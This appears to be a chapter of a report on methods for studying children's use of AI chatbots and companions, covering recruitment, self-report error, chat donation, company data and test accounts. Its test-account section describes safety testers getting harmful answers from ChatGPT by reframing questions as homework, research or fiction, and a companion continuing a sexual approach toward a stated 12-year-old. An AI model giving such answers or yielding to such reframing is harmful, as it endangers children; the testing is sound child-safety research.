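Researchers have to rely on judgement when deciding what to offer younger children. A 6-year-old may know that money buys things without knowing whether £10 is a lot for an hour, and a toy on the table in front of her may tempt her more than any sum. A 10-year-old can compare the offer with her pocket money, but may not think about what she is giving in return. A small present puts little pressure on either child if she hears about it only after deciding whether to take part and can keep it if she stops.

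When researchers pay for young children to take part, the money tends to go to the parent. Atchison and colleagues left 5- to 12-year-olds out of their payment experiment because the parent would have received the reward while the child was swabbed. Payment also goes to someone other than the child when researchers pay schools for each parent who agrees, as Glenny and colleagues did.

Forster's prize is fairer because a refusal also earns it, but it would still reward Dana for giving her father a letter that she has good reason to hide. Sending every family the same letter about young people and AI would reduce the risk.

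Payment for sharing chats should not depend on how many a teenager shares or how intimate they are, or she will have a reason to share more than she meant to. The payment also has to reach her discreetly. If gift cards go only to pupils who use AI companions, one that arrives by post would reveal to her parents that she uses them.

### A plan for recruiting teenage companion users

The table rates recruitment steps for a team that wants to survey 13- to 17-year-olds in several schools about AI, then ask some of them to share their AI chats. "Tested" means that at least one randomised experiment with young people or their parents suggests the step raises participation, even if the gain is uncertain. "Plausible" means that weaker evidence supports the step, and "untested" means that only reasoning supports it.

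| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Give each school one named researcher who prepares and chases the forms | Plausible | Schools that turned Forster's team down, and gave a reason, mostly lacked capacity |
| Tell parents that a letter is coming, then send one with the child's name and the school's logo | Plausible | Response rose in Melbourne, but several other things changed too |
| Reward pupils for returning the form, whether the answer is yes or no | Tested | Six London schools and a vaccination form |
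| After two weeks, send a fresh copy to parents who have not replied | Tested | 63% agreed, against 57% with one letter, possibly by chance |
| Hold the survey in lesson time | Tested | About 90% responded, against 28% in their own time |
| Seat pupils so that nobody can see a neighbour's screen, and offer a quiet alternative | Untested | It should make both honest answers and refusals easier |
| Pay every pupil the same, at about £10 an hour | Tested for payment, plausible for the amount | Payment raised response to posted questionnaires; teenagers call this rate fair |
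| Use a short website instead of a printed sheet to explain the request for chats | Tested | Hospital trials only, and expensive |
| Invite every pupil who took the survey to share any conversations with AI, including homework help | Untested | An invitation then reveals nothing about who has a companion |
| Advertise online to teenagers whose schools refused, and analyse them separately | Plausible | Advertisements reach many people, but those who respond may be unusual |
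| Check online recruits on a video call with the teenager and a parent | Untested | Ching and colleagues note that no evidence-based guidelines on imposters exist |

The permission rules still apply on top of this, and no step in the table makes it safe for Dana to ask her father.

The team could also test whether the words "AI companion" put families off, which nobody seems to have done. It could randomly send half of the families a letter headed "Young people and AI companions" and the other half one headed "Young people and AI", with identical text underneath that says plainly what the study will ask. To detect a rise in agreement from 50% to 60%, it would need nearly 400 families for each version. It should also compare how many heavy users each version brings in, because a heading that attracts more families but fewer heavy users would raise the participation rate while making the sample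 worse.

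## How far can children's own reports be trusted?

Researchers who can't see what children type to chatbots have to rely on what children tell them. Recruiting a child who uses companion apps doesn't help a study much if she reports never using them. Survey estimates of how many young people turn to chatbots for emotional help range from about 3% to more than half. Some of that range probably reflects real differences between countries and years, but the surveys also sampled different people and worded their questions differently.

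### How the main surveys reached children

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the June report behind the 86% figure, drew its sample from the survey firm SSRS's panel of American adults, who were recruited mostly from a random sample of home addresses. In March 2026, SSRS emailed panel members with a child aged 9 to 17. The parent answered a few screening questions and decided whether the child could take part. The child then filled in an online questionnaire, typically in about seven minutes, and both were paid. In families with several eligible children, the parent was supposed to choose the one with the most recent birthday. If parents follow this rule, they can't pick the child they consider most sensible.

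The response rate has to be calculated from other figures. SSRS screened out 285 parents, which it reports as 6% of those invited, so it must have invited about 4,750. The final sample was 1,204 children, or roughly one for every four invitations, and everyone invited had already agreed to join a survey panel. The 285 appear to include both parents who refused permission and parents with no child of the right age, so readers can't tell how many refused.

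The invitation went to the parent, so some children probably answered on a parent's phone or with a parent in the room. SSRS pretested the questions on only six young people, recruited through friends and families. Their ages ran from 9 to 17, so perhaps one or two were as young as the children most likely to misread a question.

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report that nearly two-thirds of young people who seek mental health advice from chatbots tell nobody. Their 1,009 respondents were aged 12 to 21 and belonged to the American Youth Panel of the research institute RAND, according to The Washington Times (2026). The median age was 17, and no more than about a quarter were under 15. The odds of having sought such advice were 3.65 times as high among those aged 18 to 21 as among 12- to 14-year-olds. The overall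 figure of 19.2% who had sought advice therefore mostly reflects older teenagers and young adults, and the figure for 13-year-olds like Dana is probably well below it.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. It found that 81% of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Ofcom published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) on 24 November, and Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives the details. The Jed Foundation, by contrast, reached its pupils through schools that had enrolled in its own programs.

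### What counts as turning to a chatbot

The share of young people seeking mental health advice from chatbots rose from 13.1% in McBain's team's first survey, in February and March 2025, to 19.2% in its second. With about 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error would put the rise between 3 and 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the method also changed. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* reports that the first survey drew on two other panels and asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous". The second also asked about feeling stressed, according to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026). Stress before an exam is a common reason to open ChatGPT, so the added word could account for part of the increase. The team could measure its effect by giving half of its next sample the old wording and half the new.

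Other surveys used different wording. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used chatbots for mental health support. A teenager who asked ChatGPT about a row with a friend might not call that "mental health support". The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a separate survey with the company Surgo Health, in which 12% of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 had used generative AI for their mental health. Where a published figure covered only users, the table converts it to a share of everyone surveyed.

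| Survey | Ages | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (Sandle) | Adolescents | Mental health support | Nearly 3% |
| Britain (Ofcom) | 8–17, online | Company or someone to talk to | About 7% |
| US, with Surgo Health (The Jed Foundation) | 13–24 | Using generative AI for their mental health | 12% |
| US, early 2025 (McBain's first survey) | 12–21 | Mental health advice when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
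| US, November 2025 (McBain and colleagues) | 12–21 | The same, or when stressed | 19.2% |
| US, March 2026 (Common Sense Media) | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | About 32% |
| US, schools (The Jed Foundation) | Middle and high school | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |

The share tends to rise as the question's wording moves from a clinical purpose to an ordinary mood. A journalist who compared only the first and last rows could make the habit look rare among English teenagers but shared by half of American teenagers, even though the two questions were worded differently.

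"Companion" is an even looser word. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that half of 13- to 17-year-olds used companions regularly. Gülen's *72% of US teens are now using AI companions* (2025) puts the share who had ever used one at 72%, from a sample of 1,060 teenagers. According to Robb, the teenagers first read a list of things people can do with a companion, such as chatting about their day, talking through feelings or role-playing with fictional characters. The definition excluded homework helpers, but ChatGPT can do everything on the list. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about her day could reasonably say she had used a companion, and so could one who talked to a Character.AI boyfriend every night.

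In Ofcom's survey, the share of British children who have had a chatbot companion depends on whether role-play counts as companionship. Only 9% of the children who used chatbots said they used them for company or someone to talk to. But among 13- to 17-year-olds who used chatbots, slightly more than a third had role-played with one, which could include asking it to act like a human, as the Bangladeshi news outlet bdnews24 (2026) reports.

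Defining AI use for mental health by product would miss most of it. In the Surgo Health survey, 69% of those who had used AI for their mental health had used tools not designed for that. Counting only purpose-built apps would have reduced the share who had used AI this way from 12% to under 4%. It is safer to ask children what they did, then which app they used, and to report both.

### Errors that change with age

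The best experiments on how children answer questions predate chatbots, so they show what kinds of error to expect in AI research but not how large those errors will be.

In *Do Young Children Always Say Yes to Yes–No Questions?*, V. Heather Fritzley and Kang Lee (2003) asked 2- to 5-year-olds about familiar and unfamiliar objects, and some of the questions contained nonsense words. The 2-year-olds tended to say yes whatever the question, while the 3-year-olds' results were mixed. The 4- and 5-year-olds had no such bias when they understood the question, but tended to say no when they didn't. So if a 5-year-old says no when asked whether her toy uses AI, it may be only because she doesn't know the word.

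Older children also answer questions that have no sensible answer. When Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve (1980) asked 5- and 7-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?", nearly all of them gave an answer, presumably because they assumed that an adult wouldn't ask without a reason. If a researcher asks Idris, the invented 8-year-old, whether Bean is his friend, he may form an opinion on the spot. The researcher can check by asking the question both ways round at different points in the session. If Idris agrees both that Bean is his friend and that Bean is not his friend, his answers show a tendency to agree rather than an opinion about Bean. Telling him that "I don't know" is a good answer too should also help.

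*Using the Fun Toolkit and Other Survey Methods to Gather Opinions in Child Computer Interaction* (Janet Read and Stuart MacFarlane, 2006) describes a rating scale of five faces running from "awful" to "brilliant". Younger children mostly choose the happiest face, whatever they have just tried. If 50 of 60 eight-year-olds rate a chatbot "brilliant", we can't tell whether they liked it or were being nice to the person who brought it. The toolkit also asks children to rank several activities and say whether they would do each one again. Ranking makes even a child who calls everything "brilliant" show a preference between, for example, the chatbot, drawing and a board game.

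By adolescence the bigger worry is concealment. Charles Turner and colleagues (1998), in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, randomly assigned 1,690 American males aged 15 to 19 to a paper questionnaire or to a computer that read the questions through headphones. Reports of sex with other males and of injecting drugs were at least three times as common on the computer, even though the paper form was already private by ordinary standards. Part of the difference may come from poor readers, who could follow the spoken questions more easily, but the result still means that a school survey on paper can miss most cases of a stigmatised behaviour.

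Nancy Brener and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned high school students to answer questions about risky behaviour either at school or at home, and either on paper or on a computer. Students admitted to more at school than at home, and the setting made more difference than whether they used paper or a computer. If the same holds for chatbot use, surveys that reach children through a parent's email will tend to find less private use than classroom surveys. The Jed Foundation's higher figures fit this pattern, although its choice of schools and its wording could also explain them.

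Some children will decline to answer a question if given the option. In Common Sense Media's survey, 17% of children who used chatbots reported that one had shown or said something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and another 6% declined to answer. If all the children who declined had had this experience, the true share would be 23%. Researchers should offer the option to decline whenever they can, because some children who would otherwise answer falsely will use it, and researchers can calculate how much missing answers could change the result.

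McBain's finding about secrecy has a similar limit, because it covers only those willing to tell the researchers. Of every 1,000 respondents, 192 said they had sought advice from a chatbot, and about 122 of these had told nobody. If another 50 had hidden it from everyone, including the researchers, the share who had sought advice would rise to 24%, and the share of advice-seekers who had told nobody would rise from 63% to 71%. The survey figure is therefore more likely to understate secrecy than overstate it.

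### Time, and what the device recorded

People of all ages are bad at estimating how long they spend on their devices. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Discrepancies between Logged and Self-reported Digital Media Use*, Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that compared people's estimates with phone or computer logs. The correlation was about 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Most participants were adults, and nothing suggests that a 10-year-old would do better.

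Errors this large can hide a real effect. Suppose time spent with an AI companion and loneliness have a true correlation of 0.3. If children's estimates track their actual time as loosely as in Parry's studies, and the errors are unrelated to loneliness, a survey will show a correlation of about 0.11 (0.3 × 0.38). A team would need roughly 600 pupils to detect that reliably, compared with about 85 with accurate measurements of time. But the errors may be related to loneliness. A lonely teenager who feels bad about her chatbot habit might overestimate it, and the survey would then show too strong a link.

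Children find it easier to choose a broad category of use than to estimate hours. Common Sense Media's respondents chose between daily, weekly, monthly and less often. Most children can do this, but "weekly" covers both a child who asks one question every Sunday and one who talks for three hours every Saturday. Logs have limits too, because families share tablets and a log may not show which sibling was typing.

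### What parents' answers miss

For the youngest children, researchers usually ask a parent instead. In *Young Children's Use of Smartphones and Tablets*, Jenny Radesky and colleagues (2020) compared parents' estimates with usage data from devices used by 3- to 5-year-olds. About 36% of parents underestimated their child's use and 35% overestimated it. Errors in both directions may partly cancel out in an average, but they make it hard to tell which children are heavy users.

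Parents can see how long a child spends with a chatbot, but they learn what a conversation was about only if the child mentions it or they read it. Common Sense Media found that 33% of children who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot had told a trusted adult. A survey that asked only parents would therefore find this problem in at most about 6% of child chatbot users instead of 17%, unless parents had found out some other way. Only 7% of all McBain's respondents had both sought mental health advice from a chatbot and told anyone, including friends.

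It is better to ask both children and their parents, and several organisations now do. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, presents what parents say about their teenagers' AI use in a separate chapter. When the two accounts differ, the child isn't automatically right. A child may boast, and parents may be better witnesses to lost sleep or a bad temper after the phone is put away. But the child is better placed to say whether a conversation took place and what it was about, because the child knows this first-hand.

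### Interviews

With a questionnaire, researchers can't ask what Dana meant or easily follow a change over months. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's discussion paper on companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), is partly about harm that builds up over a long series of conversations in which no single message looks alarming. Interviews suit this kind of question better, but they again involve an adult whom children want to please.

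When a team interviews both a child and a parent, the order matters. If Ruth, the researcher from the invented study, hears from Idris's mother that he has lost interest in Bean, she may ask him why he got bored. Idris may then agree that he did, and he may also assume that the two adults have talked about him. Ruth should interview Idris first, and she shouldn't use anything he says to prompt his mother.

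Specific events are easier to describe than habits. In *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, Figueiredo (2025) spent seven weeks online with a group of 23 children (aged 9 to 11), parents and teachers in Brazil. Alongside interviews and observation, she held "critical-incident" sessions, in which people go back over a particular event in detail, and had participants check her findings. The children moved easily between using voice assistants for school, discovery and entertainment, so a survey that allows only one "main purpose" could miss some of their use. But they mostly used Google Assistant and Siri, and talking to those is very different from confiding in an AI companion.

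A researcher can also ask a child to re-enact a chat. If asked what she talks about with her companion, Dana would probably say "stuff". She might produce something much closer to a real chat if she were given a blank window that isn't connected to any AI and asked to type how she might start after a bad day at school. She would also leave out whatever embarrasses her, so the result shows only what she is willing to share. With a journal that asks two short questions each evening, she has to remember back only hours instead of months. But writing down every chat may make her chat less, and her father could find the journal.

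In classrooms, researchers can question children even sooner after an event. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (Ocumpaugh, Paquette and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that monitors the log of a learning program and alerts an interviewer when a pupil does something the team has decided is interesting. The interviewer then asks the pupil about it, usually for under five minutes, before the pupil has had time to forget or reinterpret what happened. With an AI tutor, the trigger might be a pupil's third request for the full answer.

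To account for leading questions, researchers using the manual code a pupil who says unprompted that she hates homework differently from one who says so after the interviewer has raised it. This is good practice in any interview with children. The method needs access to the program's internal data, which a company can refuse to give. It also needs an interviewer to be present, so it can't be used in Dana's bedroom at eleven at night.

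### Playing with AI toys

For children who can't yet fill in a questionnaire, many researchers use co-design, in which children try out a technology with adults and suggest changes. Dangol and colleagues ran their AI toy study this way in October 2025 with KidsTeam UW, a standing design group at the University of Washington.

The team recruited the eight children, aged 6 to 11, through mailing lists, posters and word of mouth. Their parents consented and the children assented. The children already knew the adults and were familiar with design activities. Three said they used AI every day, and one said he never did. A 7-year-old girl wasn't sure whether she used it, so a yes-or-no question would have forced her to guess.

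Each of the two sessions lasted about 90 minutes and began with a snack and a warm-up question. Children and adults then spent 45 minutes in small groups. The children played with three talking toys made by Curio, called Gabbo, Grem and Grok, and told the adults what they liked and disliked. They also completed comic strips to imagine what might happen next between a child and a toy. At the end, the groups presented their ideas to one another. The researchers had trained the adults to notice when a child or adult was dominating a group.

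The conversations often broke down. When they did, the children provoked the toys rather than walking away, and their play became more hostile as it went on. A survey would probably have missed this, because no one would have thought to ask children how often they try to annoy their toys, and a child who enjoyed it might not have admitted it to an adult.

The study can't reliably show how common any of this is. Three of the eight children, or 38%, were daily users, but even if the team had drawn the children at random, which it didn't, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Families who sign up for a university design group are likely to be comfortable with technology and with researchers. A shy child who had never met the adults might have played politely with Grem and praised it. Children also behave differently in a group, where provoking a toy makes the others laugh.

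A study of eight children is much better at revealing that a behaviour occurs than at showing how common it is. If one child in five would provoke a toy, eight randomly chosen children would include at least one such child 83% of the time. For a behaviour found in one child in 20, the chance falls to 34%, so finding no distress in a small study is weak evidence that the toys distress nobody. The sensible next step is a larger study that measures how common the small study's findings are, with questions in the words the first group used.

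## What can chat records, test accounts and simulated children show?

If Dana ticks "never" beside the question about companion apps, her chat records would show that she has used them. The records contain what she typed and what the chatbot replied, so they don't depend on her memory or honesty. Researchers can ask children to share these records or get them from the company that stores them. They can also study chatbots without involving children, by posing as a child on a test account or having a language model write a child's messages.

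### How a child donates her chats

In **data donation**, a person gets a copy of her own records from a company and gives some or all of them to researchers. The company doesn't have to approve the study, since the user is only asking for her own data. In an invented example, a university team would like to read the chats of Leila, a 16-year-old who has talked to a general chatbot most evenings for a year.

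1. **Agreement.** An ethics committee approves the study. Leila agrees, and so does a parent unless the committee has waived parental permission. If the team recruits through her school, the head teacher has to agree too.
2. **Export.** Leila requests her data in the app's settings and receives a file. If an app has no export, she has to take screenshots.
3. **Removal of names.** A program on her own laptop discards her account details and replaces names, phone numbers and addresses with labels such as "Friend 1". The team never holds the original file.
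4. **Review.** Leila looks through what is left and deletes anything she wants to keep private.
5. **Upload.** She sends the edited copy to the team, and can ask for its deletion until a set date.

The third and fourth steps protect Leila less than they seem to. Suppose her file mentions friends and relatives by name 400 times and the program recognises 95% of the names. Twenty will stay in the file, and the program will also miss a friend she describes as the only girl on the boys' football team. If the file has 20,000 messages and she spends three seconds on each, the review will take almost 17 hours. She will probably search for a few words that worry her and approve the rest. The team would do better to ask for one month of chats, which she might read in full.

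Leila's friends haven't agreed to take part. She may have told the chatbot about a friend's eating disorder, or pasted in the friend's messages and asked what they meant. Researchers don't ask permission from friends mentioned in interviews either, but an interviewer can change the subject, while a chat log already contains whatever Leila shared. The team can't ask for the friend's consent without revealing what Leila said about her. Under the US rules, a person counts as a research subject if researchers obtain private information that identifies her, so a careless upload could make the friend a research subject without her knowledge. The program should therefore delete pasted messages from other people, even if this makes some conversations hard to follow.

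Children who donate their chat records are unlikely to be typical. The Welsh pupils who let Morgan's team link their medical records were better off than those who refused. Teenagers are probably less willing to share their chats than their medical records, which most have never seen. A girl who has told a chatbot a secret may be more likely to refuse than one who is proud of the stories she writes with it.

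Donors' deletions then remove more evidence. If 10 of 100 donors have written about self-harm and six of them delete those messages, the team will find self-harm in 4% of the files instead of 10%. The team can at least estimate a range for the true share if its program counts how many donors deleted something, without keeping what they deleted. If 30 did, the true share among donors is between 4% and 34%.

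Even a complete chat record needs interpreting. A teenager who writes "I don't want to be here any more" could be complaining about a maths lesson, playing a role or asking for help, and the next message may not make clear which. Donated chats are therefore most useful alongside an interview in which the teenager can explain them. Before the first file arrives, the research team also needs a plan for handling worrying messages.

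### Records that companies hold

A company already has all its users' records, so it doesn't have the problem of people refusing to take part. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and that less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes.

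These figures measure time spent better than any survey could, because people estimate it badly, but they show less than they appear to. The average would be just under 15 minutes if 90% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other 10% used it for 100 minutes. The three-hour figure needs a time period, because 2% of teenagers reaching three hours on an ordinary day would be far more worrying than 2% reaching it at any time since they joined. Two per cent of a million teenage users is 20,000 people.

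The reminder figure doesn't show that reminders work, because it has no comparison and many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could test whether they work by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of long conversations and comparing how soon those conversations and the rest end.

The figures also exclude any 14-year-old whom OpenAI's system takes for an adult. OpenAI's earlier study, *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025), was the largest to date of how consumers use the product, but it didn't count under-18s, as Slashdot noted. Children who had given a false age were presumably counted as adults.

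Researchers in studies like these don't ask users for consent. The Roblox researchers at least had approval from an ethics committee, which a company studying its own product usually doesn't need. How much the company intrudes on users' privacy depends on what it does with their records. Adding up minutes of use reveals little about anyone, and software that sorts messages by topic without a person reading them reveals somewhat more. It is much more intrusive for an employee to read a 13-year-old's account of her parents' divorce, and I don't think a line in the terms of service makes that acceptable.

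Outsiders can't check the numbers that companies publish or see the ones they don't. A company could let independent researchers run their own calculations on its systems and take away only the totals. This would protect users about as well as the current arrangement does.

### The Character.AI archive

When a company goes bankrupt, its chat records may pass to someone else. After Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, news reports warned that users' chats were for sale. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), partly confirms this. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million and will receive its accounts, characters and chat histories. The company disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner intends to keep running the app. It also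 states that no under-18 accounts, or their data, will transfer. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

The exclusion only works for children the company knows are children. State attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. They also told the court that minors used the platform without adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025. If Dana's app were Character.AI, her account would give her age as 19, so her chats would go to the new owner along with the adults'.

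The deal the company signed in November depended on a court order transferring users' chats without their further consent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The court has since ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

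But some Character.AI chatbots had promised to share nothing without the user's permission. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department filing that calls the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quotes one such promise. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) gives a similar promise from a chatbot posing as a therapist.

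Both facts matter to a team that gives children a commercial chatbot. Ruth promised Idris that she would make the company delete his chats, and she can't keep that promise if the company has sold them. Her contract should require the company to delete the chats when the study ends and before any sale. Keeping them on the university's own servers would be better still. She should also ask Bean whether its conversations are private before Idris does. If it answers yes, Idris will hear two different accounts and may prefer Bean's.

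### Test accounts

To use a test account, an adult signs up as a child, sends messages a child might send and records the replies. No real child sees a harmful answer, and the team can put the same question to several products, which it couldn't do with real children.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until 2026, published such a test in November as *Safety Not Found*. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers set up four free ChatGPT accounts, one each for the United States, the UK, Ireland and Canada. Each belonged to a supposed 13-year-old and was linked to a parent account, and the team left each pair unused for at least a day. Between 13 and 16 October they asked each account the same 30 questions, each in a new conversation. The questions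 were split equally between eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often describing the question as homework, research or fiction. This produced a harmful answer in another 49 cases, for a total of 98, or 82%. When OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, the team counted its unfinished attempts as safe.

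Two of the four parent accounts, the British and the Irish, received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish account later received another. The American and Canadian accounts received none, though the team kept checking for at least five days. No account received a warning about eating disorders, although half of the first answers on that subject were harmful. In its press statement, published in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the group said that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That is fair if every worrying conversation counts as a case, since there were only three alerts, but a reader could easily take it to mean that almost no parents were told, when two of the four were.

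The alert result is also very uncertain because it comes from only four accounts. If they were a random sample of parent-linked accounts, the true share that would produce a warning could be from about 7% to 93%. Each country had only one account, so the pattern doesn't show that alerts work better in Britain than in America.

OpenAI had already objected to a similar test, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers sent over 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version appeared. They received no alerts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, although some protections, such as the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, held up. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were working. The one-day wait in the later test answers most of that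 objection.

The Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. New test accounts are therefore a good guide to what happens when a teenager in crisis has just signed up, but probably a poor guide to what happens when a teenager has confided in ChatGPT for months. A team could cover both cases by running some accounts for two months before the test begins.

*Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes the group's earlier test, in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds with 20 set prompts each and got harmful advice about half the time. The fall from about half to 41% isn't good evidence that ChatGPT improved, because the number of questions and accounts changed between the tests. Asking the same questions each year would give good evidence, provided the group kept some of them secret so that the company couldn't prepare for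 them.

### Companions against general chatbots

OpenAI's objection to *Safety Not Found* was that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. Ryan Brewster, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and his colleagues did compare products in a research letter in *JAMA Network Open*, which HealthDay (2025) summarises. The letter covers 75 conversations in which 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants responded to simulated teenage health crises.

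| Share of conversations in which the chatbot… | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 83% | 22% |
| Responded with empathy | 93% | 42% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

Companions surprisingly did worse on empathy, even though they are marketed as warm. Some may have stayed in character when the teenager needed them to stop role-playing. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, even with an average of only three conversations per chatbot. But the results are more than a year old, and Character.AI has since barred minors from open-ended chat. At the time, only nine of the 25 chatbots verified users' ages.

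Short tests made up of clearly worded questions can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Klein (2025) reported in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that testers from Stanford University and Common Sense Media spent four months evaluating ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots did well on tightly scripted prompts with obvious warning signs, and much worse in longer conversations closer to how teenagers talk. ChatGPT pointed to mental health resources when a tester mentioned cutting, but suggested pharmacy products for the scars when a tester wrote of "scratching" to cope.

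### From a harmful answer to a harmed child

Test accounts show what a product can do, and one conversation is enough for that. In a 2025 test of Character.AI by two child-safety groups, which Brinsa also describes, a character continued a sexual approach after the researcher had said she was 12.

How often real children get such answers also depends on how often they raise these topics. If the 41% figure held for every teenager who raised one of the three topics, and 2% of teenagers' conversations touched on them, about 8 in 1,000 conversations would produce a harmful answer. If only 0.1% did, about 4 in 10,000 would. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from the share of conversations that touch on the topics, which OpenAI could calculate and outsiders can't. Estimating children's exposure therefore takes both company records, which could show how often a topic arises, and test accounts,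 which could show how the product handles it.

Neither shows what a teenager does after receiving a dangerous answer. She may ignore it, show it to a friend or act on it. She might have found the same information through a search engine anyway, in which case the chatbot made less difference than the percentage suggests.

### Children written by a language model

Adult testers are slow and write like adults, so some researchers now have a language model write the child's side of the conversation. Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* to give parents concrete examples to react to. They used a small, cheap OpenAI model to generate a large pool of exchanges, dividing the writing among AI agents that represented children, parents and chatbot designers. Each exchange was one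 question from a child and one reply. In one, a child asks whether it's all right to climb on the roof to see the stars better.

Four parents whom the researchers knew personally helped to judge which exchanges were realistic. The team chose 12 and showed them to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. Parents often worried that the chatbot had missed the reason behind a child's question, and most wanted an immediate alert when a child raised a sensitive subject. Using invented children was sensible here because the study examined the views of real parents.

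The 12 exchanges shouldn't be treated as evidence of what children type. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that exchanges written by language models, large or small, often have limited realism. They relied on parents to judge whether the exchanges were realistic, yet they cite a survey in which 64% of parents didn't know that their teenager had used generative AI. Parents can tell whether a message sounds like the way their child talks at home, but they are less able to judge what the child types in private.

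Using only a single question and reply is another limit. In a pilot, parents took three to five times as long to check longer conversations and raised largely the same concerns, so the team dropped the longer format. That was reasonable for interviews, but Klein's report suggests that chatbots go wrong in long conversations.

A harder test would compare generated messages with real ones. Researchers could take 500 messages donated by teenagers, have a model write 500 on the same subjects, send all 1,000 to the same chatbot and compare how often each set drew a harmful reply. If the rates matched, a team could run thousands of simulated conversations before any child used a product, even if the generated messages didn't read like a teenager's. But the test depends on donated chats, so it couldn't show whether the simulation also matched teenagers who were unwilling to share theirs.

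However good the imitation becomes, a simulated child can't get lonelier over a school year. The table compares the methods on that basis.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chats | What particular children wrote and what the chatbot replied | How common this is among all children, or what effect it had | Children who refuse, and whatever donors delete |
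| Company-held records | How long known young users spend on the product, and how often a subject comes up | Why they use it, how they feel afterwards, or what they do on other apps | Children registered as adults, and figures the company doesn't publish |
| Test accounts | That a product can give a harmful answer or fail to alert a parent, and how products differ on the same questions | How often children get such answers, or whether the answers harm them | Children's own wording, and usually a long history with the chatbot |
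| Simulated children | How parents or chatbots respond to plausible messages, and where a product might fail | What children really write, or how any child is affected | Anything that neither the model nor the people checking it thought of |

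## Can children be randomly assigned to an AI companion or tutor?

Dana's chat records would show how often she confided in her companion, but not whether she would have been less lonely without it. To find that out, researchers need to know how similar children fared without a companion, and children who choose one often already differ from other children. Kim and colleagues summarise research in which teenagers who have emotionally supportive conversations with chatbots report more loneliness, and less support from other people, than teenagers who don't. They also describe social compensation, the theory that people who lack company turn to technology to make up for it, which could explain these findings even if chatbots do no harm.

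Suppose companions have no effect on loneliness. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 250 are lonely, and 40% of them use a companion, compared with 10% of the other 750. Of the 175 pupils who use a companion, 100 (57%) are lonely. Of the 825 who don't, 150 (18%) are lonely. A survey would find that users are about three times as likely to be lonely, even though the app had no effect on their loneliness.

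The team in Dana's school plans to give its questionnaire in autumn and again in spring, so it can compare users and non-users who were equally lonely in autumn. But if a girl's best friend moves away in October, the move may lead her to download a companion and also make her lonelier. The team won't be able to tell this from two questionnaires six months apart.

Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the companion. On average, the groups will then have the same share of lonely pupils and of pupils about to lose a friend, and they will also match on traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large and one is clearly lonelier by spring, the companion is the likely cause.

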